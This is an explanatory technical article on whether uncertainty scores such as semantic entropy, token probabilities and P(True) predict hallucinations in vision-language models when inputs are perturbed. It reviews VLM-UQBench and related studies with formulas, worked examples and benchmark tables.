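# Testing whether uncertainty scores predict hallucinations by perturbing a model's input

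## What the test is and what it can show

An uncertainty score estimates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Developers would like to use such scores to predict hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models present as fact. One way to test whether a score can do this is to perturb the model's input, which means damaging it in a controlled way. A researcher blurs a photograph, scrambles a question or blacks out the object that the question asks about, then runs the model on the clean and damaged versions and compares the two scores. If the score works, it should rise after the damage, and it should rise most on the items where the damage turned a right answer into a wrong one. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of this kind so far, and it tested nine models that answer questions about images.

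### Answers and hallucinations

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include Google's Gemini models and the smaller, openly available Qwen-VL models. VLMs generate text the same way as any large language model, as *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and these steps repeat.

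Wang and colleagues collect one greedy answer and ten sampled answers for every input. The model produces the greedy answer by picking the most probable token at each step, so in principle this answer is the same on every run. It produces a sampled answer by drawing each token at random according to the token probabilities, so all ten can differ. Many uncertainty scores measure how much the sampled answers disagree, while others use the token probabilities of the greedy answer.

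Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what the grader compares it with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the input, but one who works on general-knowledge questions would not, because it is true of the real world. *HalluLens* (2025) calls a conflict with the input an intrinsic hallucination and a conflict with the training data an extrinsic one. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, make roughly the same distinction, using the terms "faithfulness" and "factuality".

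The image usually determines whether a VLM's answer is correct, so most of the errors considered here contradict the input. Liu and colleagues note that one common cause is that expectations from language override what the picture shows. In their tests, Wang and colleagues use the label "correct-to-wrong transition" for items the model answered correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it. This label is easy to apply, but it gives a miscounted object the same weight as an invented one and leaves out hallucinations the model already produces on clean inputs.

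### Why anyone wants a score

If an uncertainty score is reliable, a developer can set a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. The system can then abstain, ask the user for clarification or hand the case to a person. Many of the photographs in VLM-UQBench come from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took with their phones and submitted with a question. If such a picture is out of focus, the system should ask for another one. A new picture will not help if the question is vague, so the system should ask what the user meant. Similarly, a robot that cannot tell what to do next can stop and ask for guidance.

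A model's stated confidence tends to be high whatever its answer, so simply asking the model how sure it is would be unreliable. Shorinwa and colleagues show a model that gives a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then says it is "100% confident". Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked a small Qwen model to name the dish in food photographs under 19 conditions, from clean to badly degraded. Its accuracy ranged from 0.22 to 1.00 across the conditions, while its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

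### AUROC

The usual measure of how well a score ranks cases is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting one half:

AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ · P(S₊ = S₋)

Suppose a model gives five answers. The two wrong ones, which are the positive cases, have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and a value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones.

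AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer cannot use it alone to choose a threshold. It also differs from calibration, which measures whether, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 90% confidence is fairly well calibrated, yet its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Ferdous found nearly this pattern on clean photographs, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and the average probability of the answer's tokens had one of 0.92. The 0.92 should be read cautiously because, with about 100 photographs and an accuracy of 0.99, it rests on roughly one wrong answer.

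An AUROC is also hard to interpret without knowing which cases count as positive. These can be wrong answers or poor inputs, and the same uncertainty scores can identify one well and the other badly.

### Uncertainty from the input and from ignorance

Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the input is noisy, ambiguous or incomplete, so a better model would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data could in principle supply. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey, gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If she estimates the chance at 20% but has little data, her uncertainty about that estimate is epistemic. In a photograph,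 an unreadable label would cause aleatoric uncertainty, and a plant species missing from the training data would cause epistemic uncertainty.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has problems when applied to models that generate text. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that its definitions contradict one another even in toy cases. Suppose a learner has ruled out every explanation of a coin's behavior except two, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations left.

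Conversation also makes uncertainty harder to classify, because a chatbot can sometimes resolve uncertainty that looks aleatoric by asking the user a question. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries, and a model can't learn from training which country the user has in mind, but it can ask. If a photograph is blurred, the user may likewise be able to resolve the uncertainty by taking another. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument about a coin toss, which is no longer pure chance for anyone who knows the coin's full physical state.

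Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its usual definition, "removable by more training data". In Young's example, a hidden fair coin determines the labels in situation B but has no influence on situation A, and all the training data come from A. For a label in B, the standard measure, which is the mutual information between the coin and the answer, classes all the uncertainty as epistemic and puts it at one bit. Unlimited further data from A would leave that bit unchanged, while a single observation from B would remove it. One can reply that "reducible" should mean reducible by some data, not necessarily more of the same data. Young answers that this abandons the existing definition, and that people who use it in practice mean more of the same data.

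The two quantities are also hard to separate in measurements. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They still see a use for the terms, for instance in choosing which training examples to collect, provided that authors define them precisely.

Wang and colleagues mostly avoid the dispute by asking whether the uncertainty comes from the image, the question, or a mismatch between the two. Researchers who perturb the input know where the uncertainty comes from because they made the change. But the test concerns the input, and Wang and colleagues say they do not measure the model's ignorance, which Kang and colleagues tie closely to hallucination. A score could therefore do poorly under perturbation and still catch facts the model invents in reply to a clear question, or do well under perturbation and miss them.

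### Detection, response and tracking

People who say an uncertainty score "works" may mean any of three things. Detection means the score separates poor inputs from good ones across different items. Response means an item's score rises when someone makes that item worse. The Uncertainty Reflection Rate (URR) measures response as the share of items whose score rises. Tracking means the rise is largest where new errors appear. The Hallucination Consistency Coefficient (HCC) measures tracking as the correlation between score change and correct-to-wrong transitions. A score meant to guard against hallucinations caused by perturbation needs tracking as well as detection and response.

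A made-up example shows how these can differ. Someone photographs a kitchen shelf and asks a VLM four questions about it, and the VLM answers all four correctly. The person then blurs the photograph and asks the same questions again.

| Question | Score, clean | Score, blurred | Change | Answer on the blurred picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the kettle? | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | right |
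| Is there a plant on the shelf? | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | right |
| How many eggs are in the bowl? | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | wrong |
| What is in the tin? | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | wrong |

Every score on a blurred picture is higher than every score on a clean one, so the score detects blurring with an AUROC of 1. It also rises on all four questions, so response is perfect. But the two largest rises belong to the answers that stayed right, and the change in score detects new errors with an AUROC of 0. A developer who withheld every answer scoring above 0.45 would withhold the correct answers about the kettle and the plant and show the wrong ones about the eggs and the tin.

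Even when a model is working normally, its answers can vary more about a detail that is still partly visible than about one that blur has erased. For example, blur might make a red kettle look slightly orange, so that sampled answers about its colour start to vary. If the same blur completely erases the writing on a tin, the model might answer with the most likely contents of a kitchen tin and give the same wrong answer ten times.

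Real measurements show the same pattern in a less extreme form. Semantic entropy, a score that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread, separates poor VizWiz photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wang and colleagues tested tracking on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects where the right answer is known exactly. There the change in score identified correct-to-wrong transitions with a median AUROC of only 0.60. The score level, which is the score on the perturbed input alone, did somewhat better at 0.69. The photographs and scenes differ too much to compare 0.85 directly with 0.60, but Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting uncertain inputs and tracking the hallucinations they cause are "distinct properties".

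In a starker case, Ferdous cut the brightness of the food photographs to 15% and added noise. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, while its stated confidence fell by 0.029 and its token probability by 0.057. Token probability now separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.75, which includes chance). A second small model failed in the same way. This is one dataset with about 100 photographs per condition, but such a large drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to sampling error.

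An uncertainty score may not rise steadily as the input is damaged more. *BEiTScore++* (2026), a system that judges how well a caption fits an image, reports wider uncertainty intervals as blur increases to a moderate level, but narrower ones at the strongest blur. A researcher who tested only the strongest blur might conclude that the score barely reacts. Damage can also affect answers differently. According to *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), stronger corruption hurts answers that were initially right and moves some wrong ones closer to correct. Because average accuracy mixes these two effects, it helps to track each item separately.

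### Origin of the test

The test grew out of work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, measures average performance under everyday damage, whereas adversarial tests measure performance under the worst small change an attacker could find. ImageNet-C measures classification errors but not uncertainty.

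In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how corrupted inputs affect a model's uncertainty as well as its accuracy. They reasoned that a classifier should ideally become less certain when corruption lowers its accuracy. They tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on 80 image distortions (16 types at five intensities), and also tested a text classifier on unfamiliar topics and an advertising model with some input categories replaced at random. With every method, the uncertainty estimates got worse as the data became less like the training set. Adjusting a classifier's confidence on clean data gave good results on clean data but much poorer ones under strong corruption. Ensembles, which combine several independently trained networks, performed best overall on the changed data, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Most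 methods still produced confident wrong predictions when a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of something else.

Liu and colleagues recount that "hallucination" in machine translation originally referred to translations that became disconnected from the source sentence when it was changed slightly. Later, in *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked three vision-language models to state their confidence on corrupted images. More severe corruption made the confidence estimates worse, and the models were overconfident in most experiments. Wang and colleagues extended the perturbations to the question and to how well it fit the image.

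An uncertainty score is also harder to define for generated text than for a classifier. A classifier produces one probability for each class, and one minus the largest of them is a usable score. A generative model, as Kang and colleagues explain, has no fixed list of answers and computes a new distribution at every token. It can also word the same answer in many ways. There are now dozens of competing scores. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 of them on text tasks with unperturbed inputs and found that their link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

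## Choosing and computing the uncertainty scores

Uncertainty scores for generated text are based on token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers, or the model's own assessment of its answer. Researchers developed them for text-only models, but the same formulas apply to VLMs. Wang and colleagues tested nine of these scores, oriented so that a higher value means less certainty. Some newer scores, designed for images, are themselves computed by altering the input.

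The choice of score depends partly on what the model's provider reveals. A developer running an open model can record every token's probability, but a customer of a closed model may receive only the answer's text.

| Family | What the developer needs | Cost per input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | One answer | Wording and length change the score |
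| Agreement among samples | Text of the answers | About ten answers, plus comparisons between them | Misses an error that every sample repeats |
| P(True) | Probability of the token "True" | One answer and one follow-up question | Can point the wrong way |
| Stated confidence | Text of the answer | One answer and one follow-up question | Nearly always high |

In a perturbation sweep with 150 images, each run once clean and once at each of 20 perturbation settings, a score that uses only the greedy answer requires generating 3,150 answers. A score that also uses ten samples per input requires 34,650.

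### Token probabilities

Let x stand for the image and question together, and let the greedy answer consist of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The model gives each token a probability p(y_t | y_<t, x), which depends on the input and on the tokens before it. The simplest score is the negative log-probability of the whole answer:

Sequence probability score = −Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Every extra token adds to this sum, so long answers look uncertain. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.80, while a ten-token answer scores 1.05 even if every token has a probability of 0.9. Shorinwa and colleagues note that this happens even when the long answer means the same as the short one.

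Perplexity corrects for length by taking the average:

Perplexity score = −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

(Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of this average, but taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUROC.) The two answers now score 0.40 and 0.11, which reverses their order. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that dividing by length has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it. An average can also hide a mistake, because if the first token of an answer is wrong, the tokens after it may be very probable given that mistake. If the first token has a probability of 0.3 and the next nine have 0.99 each, the average is 0.13, the same as if all ten tokens had a probability of 0.88.

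Mean token entropy uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not pick as well:

Mean token entropy = −(1/T) · Σ_t Σ_v p(v | y_<t, x) log p(v | y_<t, x)

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy at that position is 0.69. If a hundred other tokens split the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 3.00. The sequence probability score is the same in both cases. To compute the entropy, the developer needs the full distribution at every position, but some providers return only the few most probable tokens.

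Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the probability of each token with and without the input:

PMI score = −(1/T) · Σ [log p(y_t | y_<t, x) − log p(y_t | y_<t)]

The PMI score is high when a language model would have written much the same thing without the image and question. That is a sensible warning sign for a VLM, but the score penalises common words. Suppose the model gives both "yes" and "teapot" a probability of 0.9 with the input, but 0.1 and 0.0001 without it. The scores are −2.2 for "yes" and −9.1 for "teapot", so "yes" looks much less certain. PMI also needs a second pass, through a text-only model, to get the probabilities without the input. LM-Polygraph, the software library that Wang and colleagues used, skips that step and takes these probabilities from the same pass over the image and question. Their main PMI results are therefore for a different quantity from the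 one in the formula.

All four scores mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. When asked for the capital of France, a model may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean Paris but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

### Agreement among samples

Semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about wording by grouping the sampled answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues define it as the entropy of the groups:

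Semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. With token probabilities, p(c) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the totals for all groups sum to one. Without token probabilities, p(c) is the fraction of the samples that fall in the group, and this version is called discrete semantic entropy.

An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The procedure compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need between 18 and 90 judgements, depending on how many groups they form.

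Take the red kettle from the earlier example and ask a VLM for its colour ten times. On the clean photograph, nine answers are "red" and one is "brown". The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. The person then blurs the photograph, and the answers become five "red", three "brown" and two "orange":

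−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats.

The score has risen by 0.70, as it should. Now suppose the blur instead makes the kettle look plainly brown, and all ten answers are "brown". There is one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0 nats. The score has fallen by 0.33 even though the answer has become wrong.

The other agreement scores behave the same way. Lexical similarity is the negative of the average word overlap between pairs of answers, measured with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. DegMat, short for degree matrix, uses the entailment model's probability w_ij that answer i implies answer j. It equals trace(M·I − D)/M², where M is the number of answers, I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each answer, the sum of its w_ij.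 This is one minus the average of w_ij over all M² pairs, including each answer paired with itself. LUQ is one minus the average similarity between different answers. Similarity here is exp(e)/(exp(e) + exp(c)), where e and c are the entailment model's raw outputs for "implies" and "contradicts".

If the entailment model makes no mistakes and is always certain, the kettle answers give these values:

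| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | DegMat | LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: nine "red", one "brown" | 0.33 | −0.80 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Blurred: five "red", three "brown", two "orange" | 1.03 | −0.31 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Blurred: ten "brown" | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The scores differ more on full sentences. "The kettle is red" shares three of its four words with "The kettle is brown" but only one with "That one looks red", so lexical similarity rates the contradiction as closer than the paraphrase. Semantic entropy avoids this but depends on which answers the entailment model classifies as equivalent. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some sampled answers gave only the year a television service launched, 1998, and others gave the exact date. The entailment model put them in separate groups, so the entropy was high although none of the answers was wrong.

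Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on text, using 30 combinations of question set and model. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping and 0.70 for P(True). But they designed it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another run might give a different one. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

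Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much that exception matters, using text questions without perturbation. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ordinary errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Discrete semantic entropy cannot exceed 0.5 on these errors, because a unanimous error gets the lowest possible score and can at best tie with a right answer. Token probabilities and P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors than on ordinary ones, though on Llama they stayed above chance, at 0.63 each. Larger models made fewer ordinary errors, but the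 number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

This problem may be worse in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, switching their reasoning on and off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. The pattern held when Althoubi kept only the problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Token probabilities were not a safe alternative, since on the smaller model a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with it on. Wang and colleagues limited the Gemini models to zero or 128 reasoning tokens, so their results may not carry over to models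 that reason at length.

Even when an agreement score correctly predicts a hallucination, it does not identify the cause. According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), high semantic entropy cannot show whether the model lacks knowledge or failed to route information through the network. A researcher who perturbs the input at least knows what changed in it.

### Self-assessment

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when someone shows it its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. As an uncertainty score it becomes

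P(True) score = −log p("True" | x, y).

Farquhar and colleagues also showed the model its other sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. Kang and colleagues classify P(True) as usable when a provider returns only text, but the formula uses the probability of a token. Without that probability, a developer would have to ask the question many times and count how often the reply is "True".

Stated confidence requires only the model's text output, because the developer asks the model for a number between 0 and 100. Shorinwa and colleagues report that models mostly answer between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five. Many answers therefore share the same few scores, which leaves a developer few places to set a threshold, even if the scores rank answers correctly on average.

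### The four VizWiz subsets

To compare the general scores on real photographs, Wang and colleagues built four subsets from the VizWiz pictures. VizWiz already has ten crowd answers to each question, and for each photograph and question five further annotators had marked why those answers might differ. Possible reasons include a poor image, an invalid question, and an answer that is not visible in the picture. Wang and colleagues turned these votes into rules:

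| Subset | Rule | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | At most one vote for a poor image, and at most two for any problem with the question | 150 |
| Image | At least four votes for a poor image, and at most two for any problem with the question | 150 |
| Text | At most one vote for a poor image, and at least three annotators who called the question invalid or subjective | 150 |
| Cross-modal | All five annotators called the question ambiguous, or all five said the answer is not in the picture | 122 |

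The text rule also excludes items that meet the cross-modal rule. Three experts then removed pairs with errors or an unclear category. The cross-modal file has 150 rows, but 28 are duplicates.

The subsets are a little narrower than their names suggest. Of the 122 cross-modal items, 113 have ambiguous questions and only 9 have missing evidence, so this subset mostly tests questions that could refer to several things in the picture. Its crowd answers also vary more in wording than those in the clean subset. For 84% of the cross-modal items and none of the clean items, at least three annotators said that the answers differed by synonyms. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether wording alone raises the scores, using other VizWiz items whose answers differ only in wording or level of detail. After they matched these with clean items on how often people had called the question unanswerable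 and on the other reasons for disagreement, the AUROCs were between 0.42 and 0.51. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the cross-modal results, although the matched clean group had only 73 items and the researchers chose the matching after seeing the data.

### Detection across nine models

The test on these subsets measures detection, with clean items as the negative cases, so the model's answers are not checked for correctness. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy. If any other general score did better, the last column names the best one.

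| Model | Image | Text | Cross-modal | Best score above semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Cross-modal: sequence probability, 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | None |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 | Image: mean token entropy, 0.83 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | None |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | Cross-modal: DegMat, by less than 0.01 |
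| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Image and text: lexical similarity, 0.82 and 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | All three: lexical similarity, 0.73, 0.87 and 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | Image: DegMat, 0.73. Text and cross-modal: lexical similarity, 0.80 and 0.72 |

Semantic entropy is the best general score in 15 of 18 settings on the six open models, but in only 1 of 9 on the three closed models, where lexical similarity is best in 7. Many of the gaps between scores are too small to matter, because the 95% intervals extend 0.04 to 0.07 on either side of each AUROC.

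Semantic entropy detects hallucinations least well on the cross-modal subset for eight of the nine models. The exception is Gemma 4 12B, which has its lowest value on poor images. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, the cross-modal and image values are almost equal. The cross-modal subset may be hard because a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous question. If a person photographs two boxes and asks "What is this?", the model may give the same answer about the nearer box ten times, which results in low semantic entropy.

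Wang and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in AUROC comes from the source of the uncertainty and how much from the model. When they averaged the four agreement scores, the source accounted for 57% of the variation and the model for 25%. For semantic entropy alone, the source accounted for 33% and the model for 55%. The intervals around these shares overlap in both cases, so neither factor clearly dominates. Some of the model's share comes from differences in how they calculated semantic entropy. For the Gemini models, they used the number of answers in each group. For the open models, they averaged −ln p(c) over the samples, where p(c) is the sum of the group's sequence probabilities. A low value on Gemini may therefore partly reflect the cruder formula.

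P(True) did worst. Its AUROC was below 0.5 in 11 of the 18 settings on open models, meaning that the model gave "True" a higher probability on the poor inputs than on the clean ones. On Gemma 4 12B, the AUROC was 0.29 for poor images, 0.26 for poor questions and 0.33 for cross-modal items. One possible reason is that Gemma often replies that a photograph is too unclear to answer from, which is true. This can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 0.27 on poor images when the prompt left out the answer.

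Reversing the sign of P(True) would not fix it, because the correct sign can change with the model and the prompt. On Qwen3.5-9B the original sign was correct, with an AUROC of 0.77 for poor questions. On Gemma, the AUROC for poor images rose from 0.29 to 0.79 when Wang and colleagues added "Answer with a short phrase." to the questions, but it was 0.25 when they put the instruction before the question.

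The software that draws the samples can also change how the scores rank. Wang and colleagues reran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the sampling code they used for the other models, keeping the temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) the same. On cross-modal items, the AUROC of LUQ rose from 0.54 to 0.70 and that of DegMat from 0.60 to 0.76, while that of lexical similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.69. Semantic entropy changed by only 0.02 and remained the best of the four. This stability is a reason to prefer it on open models, in addition to its slightly higher AUROCs.

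These numbers have two limitations. Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which cut off 84% to 97% of the greedy answers on five of the open models. And on some models, answer length alone detects poor photographs better than any general score, so a high AUROC may partly reflect length.

### Choosing a score for a closed model

If a closed model returns only text, the developer can use only the four agreement scores and stated confidence. For short answers about images, lexical similarity is a reasonable first choice because it led in most of the Gemini settings and needs no entailment model. Its lead over semantic entropy was between 0.05 and 0.08 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was ahead by 0.02 or less on image and text items and behind on cross-modal ones. When Wang and colleagues drew a second set of ten answers from Flash, a different score performed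 best on cross-modal items, even though the best one on the first set had led by 0.041. The evidence is also limited to three models from one company.

Discrete semantic entropy uses the same ten answers, so computing it adds only the entailment judgements. It is the better choice for answers longer than a phrase, where rewording lowers the word overlap. It can take at most 42 values, because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, and this may be part of why it did worse on Gemini. But Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the full one on text, so estimating the entropy from counts is probably not the only cause. The developer should choose between the scores using a separate set of items, because the score that does best on the test items will look better than it is.

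Stated confidence also takes little compute to record, but its usefulness depends heavily on the task. Kang and colleagues tested how well scores could separate right answers from wrong ones for the closed model GPT-4o-mini. On trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.836 and semantic entropy had 0.813. On school mathematics problems, stated confidence had 0.652 and semantic entropy had 0.735.

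None of these scores can be relied on to catch the ten identical wrong answers about the kettle. Drawing more samples from the same model would not help if they were all "brown", but using a second model might. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They also trained a small classifier on the internal states of a second model as it processed the first model's answers. On science questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered, a classifier using Llama 3.1 70B separated self-consistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.825 for one using Qwen's own internal states. The method needs nothing from the first model except the text of its answers, so it should work with a closed model if the developer can run an open one alongside it. However, it requires a training set of answers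 labelled right or wrong, and Tan and colleagues tested it only on text.

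## Scores that alter the input themselves

Sampling from an unchanged input cannot expose an error that every sample repeats. Several research groups have tried to solve this by changing the input between answers, or by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the relevant part of the image. These changes are part of the score, so using such a score in a perturbation sweep alters every input a second time.

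The methods rest on two opposite but compatible assumptions: an answer is suspect if it changes when the question and image still mean the same thing, and it is also suspect if it stays the same when the visual evidence is gone. For example, a model shown a red kettle should still answer "red" after a slight blur, but it should become unsure when the kettle is blacked out.

### Answers that change when the meaning does not

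In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with text-only models. They asked GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is younger. GPT-3 wrongly answered "No", with a probability of 92%. When they reworded the question in four ways, GPT-3 answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, each time with a probability of at least 83%, so none of these answers looked doubtful on its own.

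Their method, SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification), turns this instability into a confidence value:

Confidence = Σ w_i · s(y₀, y_i) / Σ w_i

Here y₀ is the answer to the original prompt, y_i is the answer to the i-th altered prompt, and s measures how similar the two answers are. The weight w_i is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so a drastic rewording counts for less. With equal weights, the Jay-Z answers give (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.50. Subtracting this value from one gives an uncertainty score.

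Gao and colleagues tried rewording the question, adding meaningless characters such as extra question marks, and changing the system message (the general instruction that precedes a conversation). Rewording gave the best calibration in more than half of their tests. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. SPUQ halved this error on average across five models and four question sets. Most of the benefit came from the first five altered prompts.

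Some of this improvement came from raising the sampling temperature, which Gao and colleagues did in addition to rewording the prompt. When they tuned the method for GPT-4 on one question set, all five runs selected a higher temperature together with an altered prompt. Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a score ranks answers by accuracy any better, but SPUQ's confidence had the highest correlation with accuracy in most of the tests. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

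Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, extended the idea to images. They compare the model to a nearsighted person. If the person recognises an object equally well with and without glasses, they are probably sure what it is. The method has four steps:

1. Blur the image five times, with radii from 0.6 to 1.4. This is much milder than the blur in VLM-UQBench, where the radius is at least 5 pixels.
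2. Have a small language model reword the question five times, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5.
3. Pair the mildest blur with the lowest rewording temperature, and so on up to the strongest, and sample one answer to each pair.
4. Compute the discrete semantic entropy of the five answers.

Zhang and colleagues flagged an answer as a hallucination if the entropy exceeded 1. If the entropy is in bits, the five answers had to form at least three groups to exceed this threshold, because a split of three and two gives 0.97 while a split of three, one and one gives 1.37. They tested ten models on four sets of questions, and this rule classified more answers correctly than semantic entropy did in all 40 combinations. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 varied questions, it classified 82.1% correctly, compared with 72.5% for semantic entropy.

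That lead of ten percentage points may partly come from the fixed threshold. Altering the input tends to make answers more varied, which pushes more of them over the threshold. If a model is usually wrong, flagging more of its answers raises the share classified correctly even when the ranking is no better. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers without fixing a threshold. For the same model and question set, *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.823 for VL-Uncertainty and 0.813 for semantic entropy. VL-Uncertainty was ahead in ten of the paper's 16 combinations of model and question set.

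The results also depend heavily on the settings. When Zhang and colleagues tried different sizes of the rewording model on MM-Vet, the share classified correctly was 50.9% with 0.5 billion parameters, 82.1% with 3 billion and 73.4% with 7 billion. They suggest that the smallest model reworded complex questions badly and the largest added unnecessary details. Changing the range of blur lowered the result to between 74% and 76%. The published settings are the ones that scored best in each comparison. Because these comparisons used the same question set as the main result, the 82.1% is probably optimistic.

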